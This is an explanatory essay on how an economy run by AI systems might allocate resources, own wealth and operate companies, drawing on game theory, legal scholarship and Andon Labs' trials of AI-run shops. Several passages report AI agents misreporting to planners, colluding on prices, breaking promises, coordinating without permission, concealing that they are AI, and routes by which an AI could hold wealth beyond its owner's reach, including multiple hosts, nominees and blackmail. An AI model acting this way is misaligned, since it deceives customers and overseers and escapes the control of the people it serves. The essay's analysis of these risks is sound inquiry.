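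Companies have already moved some of this knowledge out of individual shops. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. By 1991, Walmart's computers were generating restocking orders for individual stores. Both examples are good evidence that a shopkeeper's knowledge doesn't have to stay in the shop, but much weaker evidence that a whole economy could be planned, because these companies could look up the price of flour or a lorry in markets they didn't run.

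Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* responds directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. In one example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong with a customer's request for more time to repay a loan. She couldn't list the cues she is responding to, and a recording would contain only what somebody had already decided to record. The essay concedes that people once said similar things about driving, which machines have since learned, but argues that reading people is a different kind of skill.

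This reply is strongest for an economy in which people still do the work. In an economy run by AI systems, the decision-maker on site is usually a machine already. What a smelter's control system has learned about its furnaces is stored in files that a planner could copy, unlike a foreman's knowledge. People's own wants would remain hard to work out, but a system trading on their behalf would have to work them out too, so this isn't a reason to prefer markets to plans.

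The essay's other argument, that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk, also applies to machines. Sony's research found no demand for a cassette player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway and people bought it. Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as saying that markets discover and even produce new information. A planner could run experiments too, by setting aside 1 TWh a year for uses it expects to do poorly. But if one system chooses all the experiments, they will tend to reflect one set of assumptions. Morita only had to overrule his own company, and if he had failed, a rival could still have tried.

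Distance would also keep some decisions local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to act on its own. Equipment on a power grid must respond to a fault within a fraction of a second, so it can't wait for a planner on another continent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralisation overall if communication and AI keep improving.

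The remaining problem is getting honest reports. Hayek wrote that local knowledge was useful only if the people who had it made the decisions or gave their "active coöperation". If a planner hands out electricity free, the exaggeration that lost the data-centre system $50 million in the market becomes profitable. By claiming $150 for its second block, the system gets 5 TWh instead of 4, and it values the extra 1 TWh at $60 million. The smelter loses 1 TWh that was worth $70 million. The smelter's system then has a reason to exaggerate too, and the planner's data get steadily worse.

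Superintelligence would make a planner better at spotting false reports and its subordinates better at writing them. The planner could discourage false reports by charging for the electricity, but that would bring back prices. The problem disappears entirely only if all the systems share a goal, because then none of them gains by misleading the others. Whether incentives undermine a plan therefore depends more on the systems' goals than on their intelligence.

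### Pacts between programs

Systems with different goals might still cooperate if they could make binding promises. Without such promises, they can face the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Suppose the data-centre and smelter systems have agreed to limit their use of the grid at busy times. If both comply, each gains $300 million. If both ignore the limit, each gains $200 million. If only one ignores it, that one gains $400 million and the other gains $100 million. Each system gains $100 million more by ignoring the limit, whatever the other does, so both ignore it and each gains $200 million instead of $300 million.

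Hadfield and Koh describe a solution that software could use and people can't, in which each system reads the other's source code before acting. Tennenholtz modelled this in 2004 and called it "program equilibrium". Each side submits a program instead of a decision, and each program can read the other. A simple version complies with the limit if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise ignores the limit. If both sides submit this program, both comply and gain $300 million each. If one side submits anything else, the other side's program ignores the limit, so the most the side that switched can gain is $200 million. Neither side has a reason to switch, even if they will never deal with each other again and no court would enforce the agreement.

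This version is fragile, since one stray comma would end the cooperation. Researchers have therefore studied programs that predict what the other side will do instead of comparing text. Both kinds of program depend on each side knowing that the code it has read is the code that will run. With today's AI, even the right code reveals little, because the behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that developers can't interpret well. Superintelligent systems might read one another much better, but they might also be better at hiding things.

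Reading code doesn't determine the terms of the deal either. If the two sides can also pay each other, the same method can enforce a split of $390 million and $210 million as easily as an equal one, so each owner would want to send the tougher negotiator. Developers can in theory give an AI agent almost any preferences, whereas people who delegate bargaining to other people can choose only among the temperaments available. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom, in which everyone sends agents so stubborn that they destroy some of the value they are bargaining over.

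The three systems could go further than a pact and merge. They would build a successor, give it control of the station, the smelter and everything else, and make its goal a weighted mixture of their goals. Its parts would then have no reason to deceive one another, which would solve the planner's incentive problem. The knowledge problem would remain, because the successor would still have to find out where each terawatt-hour was most useful. For people, the weights would matter most, because households would get electricity only to the extent that the merged goal included them, and they would have no rival supplier.

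### What existing agents do

Today's software can keep prices high without any agreement to do so. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory studies by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024), in which independent AI agents repeatedly competing on price settled above the competitive level. Assad and colleagues provide evidence from German petrol stations.

One explanation for the high prices is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early. An algorithm tries a low price, its profits fall that week for unrelated reasons, and it rarely tries that price again, so it never learns that the lower price would have earned more. If its rivals do the same, everybody's price stays high. Hadfield and Koh support this explanation by citing Abada and Lambin, who found that forcing the algorithms to explore more brought prices closer to the competitive level. A superintelligent system probably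 wouldn't make this mistake. But it might work out that all the sellers earn more when nobody cuts prices, and a regulator who had fixed the learning problem would then have to deal with a deliberate strategy.

AI agents also differ in how well they bargain. In experiments cited by Hadfield and Koh, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found "large disparities" in the deals that different agents obtained. If households and companies buy from the same power station through AI agents, the side with the weaker model may pay more.

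Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied what agents do when nobody assigns them roles such as buyer or seller. They ran 24 small simulated worlds for 25 simulated days each. Each world had six identical agents, based on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 units a day plus a little more for each call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. New energy came only from solving hacking puzzles. The six agents had three puzzles a day between them, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, so access to work was scarce, much like electricity in the power station example.

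In 12 of these worlds, which made up the main comparison, the agents made 86 transfers of energy to one another. Some were loans, and many were rescues. 34 transfers went to agents without enough energy to cover the next day's charge, and 30 of those kept the recipient running past it. But the transfers totaled 135 units, less than 4% of all the energy the agents started with or earned, and two worlds had none. In an earlier trial with no puzzles to solve, the agents sent many messages but transferred no energy.

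The main comparison was between elected agents with and without power over the work. In half of the 12 worlds, the agents elected one of their number to hand out the puzzles. In the other half they held the same elections, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the winners real control made the agents more unequal, by 0.085 on a scale from zero to one, and the winners gave themselves more of the work. Puzzles also went unassigned on fewer days, and agents spent less time shut out of work. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, won, gave the puzzles to others, and later admitted breaking the promise.

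Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. The agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, but they kept competing for office and made 36 promises of access to work. They may have sought control of a scarce resource even when their survival didn't depend on it, or they may have imitated the many election campaigns described in the human writing they were trained on. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It is also small, and its main result only just met the statistical threshold set in advance (p = 0.025). It does show that agents can start to lend, use patronage and break promises without being told to, but the designers had already given them the means to pay and to vote.

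Outside such simulations, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had communicated and coordinated without permission during a test in which they were supposed to work in isolation.

### Rivals, a bloc or one company

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "multipolar" for a future in which no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, notes that such a future might arise on its own or because people chose it for safety. It also describes Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest supporter of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely than a takeover by one system. Hanson argues that AI improves through many separate advances that spread between developers, so no project gets far ahead of the rest. If he is right, how AI systems deal with one another matters as much as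 any one system's goals.

People who favor a deliberately multipolar future hope the systems would keep one another in check. If the household system overcharged, a rival could expose it and take its customers. This requires a rival that gains by helping people, and households that still have money to spend. Without these conditions, the systems might compete fiercely and do people no good. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines such a case. The superintelligent firms don't collude, but the ones that grow fastest survive, and paying people slows a firm's growth.

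The systems might also form a bloc. Every method of cooperation described above works best among similar systems, because copies of a program recognise each other most easily and systems with the same goal have no reason to deceive one another. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents of one type might collaborate better with each other, and that a developer could sell competing firms agents that were good at keeping prices high together. People who rely on AI systems to police one another would therefore want systems from different developers, with different training, and would want to pay them for reporting misconduct. Even then, several systems might gain more from an agreement among themselves than from anything people could offer.

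The extreme case is a single company whose AI runs everything. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) treats a radical concentration of the global economy under human-level AI as a tail risk, unlikely but very serious. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also predicts larger firms and more concentrated industries as AI improves. Hanson's argument counts against this outcome, and governments could break up such a company long before it controlled everything.

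If one company did get that far, its AI would divide the electricity by plan, with no outside price to show whether the plan was any good and no rival with a reason to expose its mistakes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the company or the AI rules that country. People could learn something about the answer by comparing how many companies' systems behaved, but if there were only one company, they would depend on its own staff to find out. Splitting the AI into a thousand separately named copies wouldn't help if all of them had the same goal.

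## Could AI systems own wealth?

The AI systems that bid for the power station's electricity were spending other people's money. A system with its own money could keep what it earned, invest it and buy more electricity the next year, and no owner could take the money back. American law does not currently give any AI system a general right to own things. But ownership combines several powers, and software can already exercise some of them without a legal right.

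### The powers of an owner

Someone who owns a warehouse can store goods in it, collect rent from it, sell it and keep other people out. Different people can hold these powers of use, income, transfer and exclusion. A tenant, for example, can use the warehouse and lock the door but can't sell the building. Legal title means that courts and police will support the owner if somebody interferes.

An AI system that runs a data centre uses the machines without owning them. The company could also let it spend the data centre's income, but could withdraw that permission at any time. The system would have wealth of its own, in any useful sense, only if it could spend the money as it liked and stop others from taking it.

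Bitcoin made this possible for money. Trading programs moved large sums before Bitcoin, but they used accounts in the name of a person or company, which a bank could freeze. Bitcoin users' computers jointly keep the record of payments without a bank, and anyone who has the secret key to some bitcoins can spend them. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a program with such a key could control wealth "in its own right". One of his examples was the software that manages a network of vending machines.

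The program still runs on somebody's computer, and that person may be able to copy the key or switch the machine off. *The Agent Economy* proposes running agents in sealed sections of a chip that can prove the key hasn't leaked. This would protect against copying, but the host could still switch the machine off. An agent would have to pay several unrelated hosts to run it so that no single one could shut it down.

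A cryptographic key also protects only digital assets. It can keep a thief out of a wallet, but it can't remove squatters from a warehouse, and the police will ask who has title before they do so. An AI system can therefore hold money this way without legal protection, but to hold land, mines or factories it needs either someone with title to act for it or enough force to keep them without title.

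A trust is one way to arrange this. A trustee holds title to the property and manages it for a beneficiary, and the terms of the trust could require the trustee to consult an AI system. But the trustee owes duties to the beneficiary, who can enforce them in court. *The Agent Economy* concedes that trusts and shell companies leave agents dependent on human directors or beneficiaries.

An AI system could also use a nominee, a person who holds the title and follows instructions. If it paid someone $60,000 a year to hold a warehouse worth $10 million, the nominee could sell the warehouse and keep the money, and the system couldn't sue. At an interest rate of 5%, the right to $60,000 a year forever is worth only $1.2 million, so a selfish nominee would sell. The system would have to pay more than $500,000 a year to make obedience more profitable than selling, or find a nominee with some other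 motive, such as fear of blackmail or affection. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* cites a survey by a marketing firm in which 22% of users said they had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot. Most of them might not be willing to hold property for a chatbot, but a system might need only one person who was.

| Arrangement | What the AI system controls in fact | Who can end it |
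|---|---|---|
| Crypto wallet | All four powers, but only over digital money | Whoever controls the computers it runs on |
| Trust | Use and income, as far as the terms allow | The trustee, the beneficiary or a court |
| Human nominee | All four powers, while the nominee obeys | The nominee |

### The law in late 2026

A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) points out that companies, ships and municipalities already qualify, and describes two main theories of legal personhood. The dominant one counts anything with legal rights or duties as a person, so almost anything could become one. The other treats personhood as a bundle of particular rights and duties. Under that theory, a legislature could let an AI system own property without letting it vote.

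American law does not currently treat AI systems as persons, and some states have passed laws to keep it that way. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states that have enacted bans and 12 where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022.

| State | Status | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI |
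| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Gives a general definition of "person" |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Forbids any government body to grant AI legal personhood or recognise it |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in the state's code |
| Oklahoma | House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026; apparently not law | Would deny AI personhood |
| Missouri | Bill | Would declare AI non-sentient and deny it every form of legal personhood |
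| Ohio | Bill | Would also stop AI from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as a company executive |

The count of four is generous. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it and left only the definition. Tennessee's law is also a definition, though an explicit one. It received its chapter number on 28 April, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) was out of date when it described the bill as pending in June. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on Oklahoma's bill after 21 April, and High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the bill's sponsor hoped to revive some of his ideas.

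AI was almost an afterthought in the early laws. The sponsor of Idaho's law warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI alongside weather, plants and astronomical objects. AI Frontiers expects these laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise have recognised an AI system as a person while deciding a case. Even that effect is not quite settled in Utah, where the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law for encroaching on the courts' powers in a case that was still pending in June.

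None of the four laws addresses companies run by AI systems. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) expressly preserves the legal status of corporations and other business entities, and AI Frontiers notes that the bans leave open whether non-persons can run these entities. The Ohio bill comes closer to addressing this because it would bar AI systems from executive posts.

### Companies with no human members

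Bayern's best-known argument starts from that gap and concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business whose owners are called "members". The members adopt an operating agreement, a contract that sets out how the company makes decisions. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps.

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
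2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever an AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The AI system still legally owns nothing. The company owns the warehouse, the bank account and the AI system itself, but the AI system decides what the company does with them. Bayern calls this a close surrogate for legal personhood. The third step also removes the outside operator who could switch the AI system off, at least if the company has its own premises and power supply.

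The software doesn't need to be very clever. It needs some way to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores a claim can lose by default, but the founder could pay a lawyer in advance only to defend the company. How well an AI system could run the business day to day is a separate question.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes the last step. In Bayern's account, Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left, whatever the literal wording of the statutes, because that would defeat the statutes' purpose. Bayern replies that one-member companies also once looked like an abuse of a loophole and are now common.

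Bayern also offers two workarounds. The founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each LLC's only member is the other LLC. Ordinary American corporations cannot vote their own shares through a company they control, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule. Alternatively, the founder can leave human members in place and make it practically impossible for them to act. In a piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands who can change nothing unless they all agree.

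The workarounds are more convincing than the original because they don't depend on the disputed step. A judge who refused to recognise a memberless company would need a different reason to reject a company with one member or ten thousand. Bayern adds that one permissive state would probably be enough, since American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

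In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, extended the argument from LLCs to most kinds of company in most countries. He stressed that governments often can't tell who controls the companies they register, and that a company can move if one government becomes stricter. He considered this dangerous, and Bayern quotes him as writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises.

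This disagreement is partly about what "autonomous" means. Bayern shows that a company can exist in which no insider can overrule the software, but outsiders still can. Regulators can fine the company, a state can dissolve it, and Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on. If the company has a warehouse in Ohio, Ohio can act against it even if it is registered elsewhere. Someone also has to give the company its first assets and then give up control of it, which most founders have no reason to do.

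### Should AI systems have property rights?

If nobody inside a company can overrule its software, people harmed by the software need to know whom to sue. Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to make AI agents accountable, and whether agents need wealth depends largely on which one is chosen.

One option is to register every agent to an identified person or organisation that answers for everything it does. Hadfield and Koh see a problem with fairness and incentives. Legal systems rarely hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an employer is normally responsible only for what an agent does within the authority it was given. An instruction to make $1 million leaves that authority very vague. If the agent makes the money by defrauding pensioners, its owner may have had no idea.

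Legislators can still make people bear the loss when an AI causes harm. Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) describes a California law that bars developers from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Ohio's bill would make owners or developers responsible. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that lawmakers and legal experts worry that a company could blame its software. These measures address that worry, but they don't help when the developer is bankrupt or nobody can find the owner.

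The alternative is to make the agent a legal person, as lawmakers did with the corporation. People could then sue it in its own name, but they could collect damages only if it had assets that a court could seize. An agent with $50,000 that causes $2 million of damage can repay only 2.5% of it. It also has no more to lose from causing $2 million of damage than from causing $50,000. To make agents properly accountable this way, the law would have to either let them become fairly rich or require them to buy insurance.

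The kind of asset matters as much as the amount. *The Agent Economy* proposes wallets that would let agents trade without courts. A program on the payment network would hold the buyer's money and release it once the seller proved that the work was done. This works for a calculation that a computer can check, but hardly for a roof repair. Worse, a wallet that no court can open is useless as security for damages, because wealth makes an agent accountable only if somebody can take it away.

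The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make the fullest case for giving AI systems property rights. According to AI Frontiers, they think advanced AI systems could usefully own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. An agent that pursues goals needs money and computing power to reach them, so it has a reason to avoid fines, whether or not it feels anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein also argue that without these rights, people and an AI system with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other first. Rights to own and trade would give both sides a stream of small gains that a conflict would end.

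That argument is serious when applied to systems that are strong enough to be dangerous but still need something from people, and it weakens as they need less. If trade with people is worth $1 billion a year to an AI system and seizing their assets would bring it $1 trillion, the prospect of losing the trade won't deter it for long. The argument also assumes that people will keep their promises to a system they could still switch off.

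AI Frontiers lists several objections. Fines deter corporations because the people inside them fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders, and an AI system might not react the same way. A developer could also copy an agent thousands of times. If each copy had its own rights, the owner of the original, or the copies acting together, could gain enormous influence. A capable system could use property, contracts and companies to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, though AI Frontiers adds that a powerful enough system might do so without legal status.

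AI Frontiers nevertheless opposes blanket bans and prefers narrower ones, for instance on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. Lawmakers could in principle give agents just enough property to pay for the damage they do, but that limit might be hard to maintain. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects the law to recognize some form of AI personhood eventually, because law develops by analogy, and if a court let agents own a damages fund, lawyers would soon argue that agents should own other property, such as a warehouse.

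There is also a moral case for letting AI systems own property, because denying it to them might wrong them if they became conscious. In a survey cited by The Regulatory Review, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade. But even a conscious system might need protection from cruelty far more than property.

### Would people remain the last shareholders?

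Alexander's idea of humans as the "stockholders of last resort" assumes that every chain of ownership leads back to a person. Bayern's pair of LLCs is a counterexample, because each LLC owns the other and the chain never reaches a person.

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander allowed for a few non-human owners. He imagined a philanthropist setting up an automated charity with a permanent preference for mathematical research, so that 0.1% of the basic preferences guiding the economy were not human. He wasn't very worried, because such entities would be only as powerful as their share of the money, which is reassuring if that share stays at 0.1%.

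As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that capital earns 100% a year. AI systems start with 1% of it and reinvest their entire return. People own the other 99% and consume half of their return. AI wealth then doubles every year, while human wealth grows by 50%.

| Year | AI holders' share of all capital |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 25 | 93% |

In general, if AI holders start with a share a, capital earns a return r, and people reinvest a fraction s of what they earn, the number of years until AI holders own half is

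T = ln[(1 − a)/a] / ln[(1 + r)/(1 + sr)]

With the numbers above, T is just under 16 years. The starting share makes little difference. Alexander's charity, with 0.1%, would need 24 years. The return matters far more. AI holders with 1% would need 44 years at a 25% return, which is what the machines in the earlier growth example earned after wear and tear, and 191 years at 5%. Without extraordinary returns, governments would have generations to respond.

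People don't get poorer in this example. After 16 years they have about 650 times their initial capital and consume about 650 times as much. They could still lose out on goods in fixed supply. If AI holders want the same land or the same 8 TWh of electricity, the price depends on what both sides can pay, and people's share of the bidding power has fallen from 99% to half.

The weakest assumption is that people go on consuming half of their return. Someone whose wealth has grown 650-fold might struggle to spend that much. If people kept their spending at its first-year level, they would soon be reinvesting nearly everything, and the AI holders' share would never rise above 2%. The high returns that make the takeover fast would therefore also make it easy for human owners to prevent by saving. This protects only people who own capital, so a few thousand families could keep 98% of it while everyone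 else had nothing.

A tax would stop AI holders' share of wealth from growing only if it targeted them. If the government taxed everyone's returns at 50% and spent the money, AI holders would still reinvest more than people do, and they would own half of all wealth after 25 years instead of 16. A 50% tax on AI holders alone would cut their growth to the human rate and keep their share at 1%. But the tax office would have to find them, and nominees and cross-owned companies would make that difficult.

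A legal bar on AI ownership wouldn't need to block every investment either. If it kept AI systems from owning land, factories and shares, and their remaining investments earned 50% instead of 100%, their share of wealth would stop growing. Current state laws wouldn't do this, because AI systems could still invest through companies.

The calculation also counts who holds legal title to wealth, which may not show who controls it. A woman whose savings are in a fund that an AI system manages appears in the table as a human holder. If she doesn't know what the fund does and has nowhere better to move her money, she has formal authority over her capital, but the system has the real authority. People could therefore own 99% of everything, as Alexander expected, and still decide very little about how it was used.

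The bluntest remedy is for a government to seize AI wealth. Seizing a quarter of it every year would hold the AI holders' share steady, and a single seizure in year 16 that cut their share back to 1% would set their growth back 16 years. Seizure would be far easier while they owned 1% than after they owned half, when they could afford lawyers, lobbyists and perhaps security forces. It would also damage the bargain Salib and Goldstein have in mind, because an AI system that expects to lose everything has little reason to respect other people's property. A steady tax would do less harm, since the system could plan for it and would still have wealth to lose.

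## Could AI systems found, run and close companies?

Bayern's memberless company needs a human founder, and the battery company in Alexander's story already had a product and customers before any of its people left. In an economy run by AI systems, the systems would also have to start companies, find money for them and close the ones that failed. Since 2025, AI agents have done parts of this work for vending machine businesses, a shop and a café. People funded all of these businesses and could close them at any time.

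### Vending machines, a shop and a café

Anthropic ran the first trial in spring 2025 with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People at Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

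Claudius lost money, most steeply on tungsten cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. One employee had requested a cube as a joke, and others then wanted them too. At one point Claudius claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but thought better tools and models could fix many of its failures.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. In the same promotion, it offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It eventually calculated costs of about $493,000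 against $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs what to do, and cancelled the orders.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared in the project's second phase, after Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, showed it what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Some of the improvement may have come because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal had not tired of this when they tested a similar machine in their newsroom. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recounts how they manipulated the machine into giving away its entire stock, and Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

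Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five attempts. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Scores have risen quickly, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best agent's score.

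In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells candles, snacks and books, and put Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model, in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

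Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm. PBS's *The barista is human* (2026) describes how people make the coffee there while an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages almost everything else. Figures from UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, suggest sales of only around $200 a day in the first month, although PYMNTS titled its article *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

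| Business | Period | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Seven vending machines | To August 2025 | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit (Andon Labs) |
| Wall Street Journal machine | Late 2025 | Started with $1,000 and went bust (Futurism) |
| Andon Market | From spring 2026 | About $13,000 lost by its first results (bzh.life) |
| Andon Café | Mid-April to mid-May 2026 | Over $5,700 in sales; under $5,000 left of more than $21,000 (UNB) |

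Most of these figures come from the companies running the trials. Andon Labs has an interest in making AI-run businesses look important, but it has published enough embarrassing failures to make its reports fairly believable.

### Starting a company

Suppose an AI agent wants to start a company that buys worn-out car batteries, tests them, and sells the good ones to people who want to store solar power.

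Nobody has to approve a business idea, and agents can already do some of the research for one. Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when a customer asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, and it started a pre-order service at another customer's suggestion. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. In all these cases a customer had pointed out the opportunity, and people had already chosen the kind of business. The trials therefore don't show whether an agent can tell a promising gap in the market from a hopeless one.

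The battery company then needs money. Luna applied for a loan, but its starting budget came from Andon Labs. The shop's lease shows why a landlord or a bank would want a person or an established company behind an agent. Three years' rent comes to $270,000, far more than the $100,000 Luna had, so the landlord had to rely on Andon Labs. Whoever signs for an agent in this way has real authority, because they will lose money if the business fails and so have good reason to study the plan first. An agent with enough wealth of its own could do without such backing.

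Registering the company is closer to a formality. A firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and Hadfield and Koh note that this makes others willing to sign contracts with it. An agent could fill in the forms for the battery company. American law doesn't treat the agent as a person, so a human or an existing company would have to act as the founder. But a founder who signs whatever the agent has drafted decides very little. An agent may be able to obtain permits too. Andon Labs obtained them itself in San Francisco, but it says Mona secured them in Stockholm (Euronews, 2026).

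Agents have also hired people. For the café, the agent advertised jobs, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop and didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. But Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, and its human staff sort out the wages if Luna cancels a shift. This limits the harm that a bad decision by Luna could do to the workers. The company promised that, for now, nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

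Claudius's response to a report of shoplifting illustrates why those limits matter. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to act as its security officer. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

The battery company could use other AI agents for much of its office work. These agents need computing power instead of wages, so whoever pays for the computing can limit how many the company uses. In Project Vend, for example, Anthropic chose to add an agent called Clothius to design T-shirts and other merchandise, many of which sold at a decent profit.

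The company also needs contracts with suppliers. Mona arranged the café's utility contracts, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to check each purchase. Luna, by contrast, found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. An operator who gives an agent a credit card no longer approves each purchase but can still cap total spending.

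Checking each purchase or message can prevent serious mistakes. Claudius and the agent that managed it were ready to fix a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on new algorithms, one of Andon Labs' agents wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it. The reviewers had real authority in these cases because they understood the proposals and had time to read them. With only seven machines, Andon Labs still couldn't read everything its agents wrote, so it used other AI models to look for misconduct in the rest.

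### Trading, growing and failing

Once the battery company opens, its agent can set prices without asking anyone. Claudius set prices badly. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could take one for free, and it raised a price in response to high demand only once. Newer models are capable enough to fix prices. In a version of Vending-Bench where several agents compete, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. An owner who never read the agents' messages wouldn't know about such a deal, but the company could still be prosecuted for it.

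Agents still buy stock badly. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the baristas' "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest purchases. These mistakes suggest that Mona had a poor grasp of what was in the building, a weakness that would be more dangerous in a battery workshop than in a café.

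In Project Vend, people rather than the AI made the bigger commitments that expansion involves. Anthropic had Claudius open in New York and London because staff there felt left out, when it couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items. A capable agent might manage a hundred battery depots nearly as easily as one, since it can run as many copies of itself as it can pay for. But it would still need a building for each depot, and landlords would want a tenant with money.

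If the battery company fails, somebody has to dismiss the staff, sell the stock, pay the creditors and end the lease. None of these trials tested whether an agent could do this well, or whether it would choose the right time to close. Suppose the company has $10,000 left. Closing now would return that money to its funders. The agent could instead spend it all on a last shipment of batteries, with a 10% chance of bringing in $50,000 and a 90% chance of bringing in nothing. The shipment would bring in only $5,000 on average, but an agent whose only goal was to keep the company open would buy it.

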